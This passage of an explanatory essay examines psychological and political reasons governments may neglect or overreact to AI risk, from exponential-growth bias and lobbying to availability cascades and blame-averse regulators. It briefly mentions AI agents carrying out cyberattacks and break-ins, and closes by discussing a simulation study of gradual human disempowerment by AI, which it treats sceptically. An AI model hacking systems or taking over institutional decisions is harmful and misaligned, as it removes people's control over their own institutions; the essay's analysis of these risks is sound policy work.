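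In another of their experiments, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days later. Some had to work it out in three-day steps. Correcting the error this way made their final estimates 173% higher than those of people who estimated the number directly, and it increased their support for social distancing.

How growth is described also affects people's estimates of it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, 90% of participants underestimated a fast-spreading disease when given its daily growth rate, compared with 67% when given its doubling time. The median answers were 15,000 and 256,000 respectively, and the correct answer was about a million. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* found that most participants also underestimated how many cases a slower spread would prevent, by more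 than their errors about growth could explain. By analogy, people might undervalue a policy that slows AI without stopping it.

Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks today, up from half an hour four months ago. If the length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 512 hours in three years. Someone who expects the length to grow by half an hour every four months will predict 5.5 hours. METR reports doubling times, which should reduce this mistake but evidently doesn't remove it.

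A low guess about the future can be sensible, because most things that grow exponentially level off eventually. Better arithmetic might also change less than one would hope. Karger and colleagues found that economists' growth forecasts differ mainly because economists disagree about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, a question these experiments don't address. The experiments also didn't test legislators, so it is only a reasonable guess that this bias plays a role in AI policy.

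### Long neglect, then sudden change

A legislature can deal with only a few subjects at a time. Other problems may grow for years until a scandal or an invention puts one of them on the agenda, and lawmakers then try to catch up all at once. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner developed this explanation and looked for evidence in public budgets.

If officials adjusted spending a little whenever they learned something new, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve. *Explaining Punctuations* plots changes in categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2009 and finds more tiny changes and more enormous ones than a bell curve would have, but fewer in between. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, 2009) compares several countries and finds that increases are more abrupt than cuts in most of them. Local governments' budgets change less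 abruptly, and the differences between countries correspond to their formal institutions.

In a later paper on this research (2020), Fatke, Breunig and Jones warn against using a common type of chart to conclude that budgets follow a precise mathematical law, as Poliscidata's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* explains. Budgets can still change in bursts without following that law. But a burst of spending does not prove that officials had neglected anything, because wars and recessions also start suddenly.

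AI policy has come in bursts. One hand-coded count of regulatory events between 2015 and 2025 found 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release and 1.00 a month afterwards. News coverage was unusually positive during the busiest period, so lawmakers may have responded to excitement as much as to alarm. The count could not show that attention caused the rules, because public interest, laws and AI's abilities were all rising together. Washington produced another burst of orders and bills in 2026, after Mythos and the July break-ins.

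Officials who had been sensibly waiting for evidence would also have acted quickly once it appeared. That explanation would be more convincing if any government had said in advance what evidence it was waiting for, but none had. The pattern also favors people who have a bill ready when an issue gets attention. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a draft before the Hugging Face breach, just as a drug bill was already before Congress when the elixir killed people in 1937.

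### Disasters without precedent

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that psychology and politics lead people to neglect rare catastrophes. A village that overgrazes its common pasture can learn from the experience and agree on limits, but nobody can learn that way from a disaster that happens only once. People also judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example, and they find it hard to care a million times as much about a million deaths as about one. The threat of a lawsuit or a lost election does little to deter someone who would not survive the disaster.

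Elections make governments more likely to neglect rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a four-year term will pass without it 96% of the time (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). A president who cancels the precautions therefore saves money and nearly always appears to have been right.

Lipsitch (2016) argues that companies and governments can have rational incentives to treat unpredictable risks as less likely than they are. A company that pays for precautions its competitors skip will have higher costs almost every year, while limited liability caps what its owners can lose if a disaster happens. These incentives don't depend on psychological bias, so teaching managers about probability wouldn't remove them.

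The public is often more worried than experts about familiar dangers, but Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes. The record on AI doesn't clearly fit that expectation. Many of the experts who warn of catastrophe are very worried, but most Americans in the September AP-NORC poll also thought AI was developing too fast, though they may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

Wiener's argument is more useful for deciding which risks call for precautions. He thinks the best reason for acting early is that people would have no chance to learn from experience, and he gives less weight to uncertainty itself. Nobody knows exactly how a new hiring algorithm will fail, but an employer can replace it after it does, whereas nobody could correct an extinction. Wiener also warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. Anyone proposing to stop AI development has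 to consider this, because a pause might, for instance, delay tools that would help contain a pandemic.

### Disagreement and rivalry as reasons to wait

Experts nearly always disagree about a new danger, and this gives politicians a respectable reason to do nothing. In a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even modest scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policies.

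Disagreement among experts should make a government less certain about a risk, but it doesn't remove the risk. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1%, another puts it at 19%, and a minister trusts them equally, the minister should plan for a 10% chance. A minister who does nothing until they agree is treating the chance as zero.

In the evidence dilemma, waiting is reasonable if better information will arrive in time to use it. A government that is really waiting for evidence should therefore be willing to help gather it. The United States abandoned the undemanding reporting rule that Winter and Bullock describe, which is hard to reconcile with wanting more information. But the rule ended along with a much broader executive order, so perhaps nobody considered it separately.

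Politicians also refuse to act because a rival country might not act. Suppose a safety rule reduces a danger that two countries share, and each country that adopts it creates a benefit of 2 for itself and 2 for the other. If only one adopts the rule, it falls behind and loses 3 to its rival.

| | Rival adopts the rule | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Country adopts the rule** | 4 | −1 |
| **Country doesn't** | 5 | 0 |

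The table shows the first country's gains. That country does better without the rule whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both end up with 0 when they could each have had 4. A treaty that both sides could verify would solve the problem. But if the rule were worth 4 to each country, a country that adopted it alone would still have a net gain of 1, so it should do so even without a treaty. Rivalry is therefore a good objection to some rules, but a poor one to effective rules that impose little burden.

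American politicians use the argument. House Speaker Mike Johnson, for example, used it to oppose rushed AI rules. In a talk published as *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Mark Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, said that many people in Congress, industry and the previous and current administrations had told him the race could not be stopped. He disagreed, and distinguished the economic and military race with China, which he wanted America to win, from a race towards superintelligence that both countries could lose.

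Beall's account is informal evidence from an advocate, and the reasons politicians give may differ from their real ones. China also introduced binding rules on generative AI in 2023 despite the same rivalry, which complicates the explanation. Those rules mostly concerned content and probably weakened China's position in the race only slightly, so they are consistent with the game in the table. Under the same game, the United States could also have adopted reporting and testing rules that placed little burden on developers.

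Competition can make governments spend too much as well as too little. Beall wanted faster military adoption of AI, protection against hypersonic strikes, and Manhattan Project-scale research on controlling AI. A government in a race may take advanced AI seriously as a weapon but neglect the risk of losing control of it.

### Lobbying and campaign money

A rule on frontier models would impose large costs on a few companies and give almost everyone else a small benefit. The companies therefore have far more reason to hire lobbyists than any one citizen has to oppose them.

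Money helps people get a hearing. In a field experiment by the political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2016), a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. Some of the requests, chosen at random, revealed that the supporters were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available for these meetings. The experiment measured only access, and a meeting with a donor may not change any votes.

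AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It prefers a single national framework to separate state laws. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. These early sums, at a ratio of about six to one, do not show what each side had spent by November.

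Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A campaign like this can affect policy even if the target wins, because other legislators may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble.

The group's larger effect on policy has been harder to see. The December bills in Congress leave stronger state laws alone, and California and New York had already passed their transparency laws. If the group's money had settled the issue, one would expect Congress to be moving towards overriding state laws. The industry may still have delayed or weakened rules that would otherwise have passed, but nobody can observe that directly. The record so far shows that companies tried to influence policy, but there is much less evidence of how far they succeeded.

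Lobbying can also produce too much regulation. A legislator who hears mainly from large companies might write rules that only those companies can easily afford to follow, as Dickinson fears.

### Too few people who understand the technology

The UN panel found that governments are short of technical staff, which could lead them to underweight AI. If nobody in a finance ministry can judge a claim that AI will soon do most office work, the safest course for an official is to leave the ministry's forecast unchanged. A ministry could also make the opposite mistake and believe a company's exaggerated claims, because its staff can't check those either.

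Beall blames part of the problem on people who were worried about AI. He says many of them used to think that discussing AGI with officials in Washington was dangerous because it might speed up AGI's development. He thinks this is why many officials either hadn't heard that AGI might arrive soon or discounted the possibility. He wants technologists to take government positions with real authority.

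It is much easier to show that the government is short of technical staff than to show that the shortage caused underweighting. In the spring of 2026, a demonstration that non-specialists could understand persuaded Trump administration officials to take cyber risks seriously, without any large increase in the number of government engineers. Technical staff may matter more for the next step, which is writing tests and judging whether companies pass them.

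### When fear spreads

Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain how fear can grow mainly because other people express it, a process they call an availability cascade. People who repeatedly hear about a danger can recall it more easily, so they think it more likely. Some also keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem callous. Activists, journalists and politicians can start a cascade deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built next to buried chemical waste. They argue that the alarm there in the late 1970s went well beyond the evidence of harm. The alarm helped persuade Congress to pass an expensive law on cleaning up toxic sites.

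Sensible people can all end up wrong by following one another. Suppose each person has private evidence about whether a danger is real, and this evidence is right 70% of the time. They state their opinions one after another. If the first two people agree, the third has reason to follow them even if her own evidence points the other way, because it is two against one. Everyone after her is in the same position. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two are both wrong, and a thousand people may then repeat their mistake even though most of them have evidence against it.

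Reassurance can spread in the same way, so cascades do not always lead to overregulation. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns about a danger sometimes do good. They suggest better protecting civil servants from sudden public demands, and creating a scientific database that anyone could use to check popular beliefs about risk.

It is unclear whether concern about AI has spread by cascade. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi show that headlines can raise people's estimates of the likelihood of a catastrophe, which is one step in a cascade, but did not test whether those people then persuaded others. When several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, they may have influenced one another. But they had also all seen the same break-ins, and independent reactions to the same evidence look much like a cascade.

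### Overreaction after a shock

After a sudden, visible harm, governments can spend too much preparing for a repeat of it and too little preparing for other disasters. Healy and Malhotra's data contain an example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government greatly increased grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Its other spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the previous election cycle to $0.53, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

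This suggests that a shock in one area can weaken preparation in another. It doesn't prove that the government spent too much on terrorism, because the firefighting grants may have been worthwhile. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, a legislature might move its few specialists to cybersecurity and leave nobody to study wages or welfare models.

By 4 December, Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI, so it had not overreacted to the 2026 incidents. The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligent AI could become an example of overreaction, since one of its criteria might cover systems that already exist. The ballot measures to restrict data centres are harder to classify. Those that protect local water or electricity supplies may be sensible, but they are a clumsy way to prevent a model from hacking.

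### Agencies blamed for what they allow

Officials who decide whether to approve products have an incentive to be too strict. They may be called before a congressional committee for approving a dangerous product, but rarely for rejecting a useful one, because the people it would have helped don't know who they are. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 500 people. Approving it saves 850 lives on average (0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500), but the official may think mainly about the 500 possible deaths.

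Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the usual American standard for drug trials, which allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass, with the one that would minimize expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, they calculated that regulators should accept a chance of 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they calculated 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient. Fear of blame cannot fully explain these mismatches, because it should have made the standard too strict for both diseases.

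All three leading bills in December would let the American government block dangerous models. An agency with that power might become too cautious, since people would blame it for allowing a model that helped a terrorist but not for the discoveries lost by blocking one. AI developers might counteract some of this pressure, as they can complain loudly about delays and have millions of customers who want the next model. No American agency has a record of blocking models yet, so this prediction is untested.

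### Why a bias does not prove a mistake

Someone who thinks AI policy is too weak can use this research to blame voters who don't reward preparation, and someone who thinks it is too strict can use it to blame a cascade of fear. Neither explanation shows that the policy is wrong. A person who is bad at predicting exponential growth can still guess correctly, for example if the growth stops.

The same government can also make both mistakes. Suppose it should spend 10 units a year preparing for a danger. The legislature ignores the danger and spends 4, then takes fright and spends 20. Limited attention explains both decisions, but critics who look at a single year will blame complacency or panic, depending on the year. They also need to know the right amount to tell how large the error was. If it were 4 instead of 10, the legislature would have made no mistake before the fright.

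Finding that figure means estimating the probability and size of the harm and the cost of preparing for it, as the imaginary treasury did with its wage tax. Sometimes an omission is visible without psychology, as when a budget office has prepared nothing for a large but unlikely loss. The biases only suggest why its officials might have left the loss out and what might stop them from doing it again.

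Limited attention is the explanation for delay with the best support in the record on AI, since activity rose after ChatGPT and again after Mythos. Politicians constantly cite rivalry with China among their reasons, and lobbying is well documented, but it is unclear how much either has changed policy. The evidence on voters and exponential growth comes from hurricanes, number series and a pandemic. It is good evidence about those subjects, but applying it to AI is still conjecture. The idea that officials would block too many models for fear of blame is also conjecture.

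Sahoo (2026) goes much further in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, claiming that a preference for visible crises over hidden problems will cause people to lose control of their institutions irreversibly. In his simulations, this takes 15 to 20 years without countermeasures and 25 to 35 years with some of them. The simulations depend on his assumptions about how institutions lose skilled staff and hand decisions to AI. They provide no evidence that real governments behave that way, so these timelines should carry very little weight in planning.
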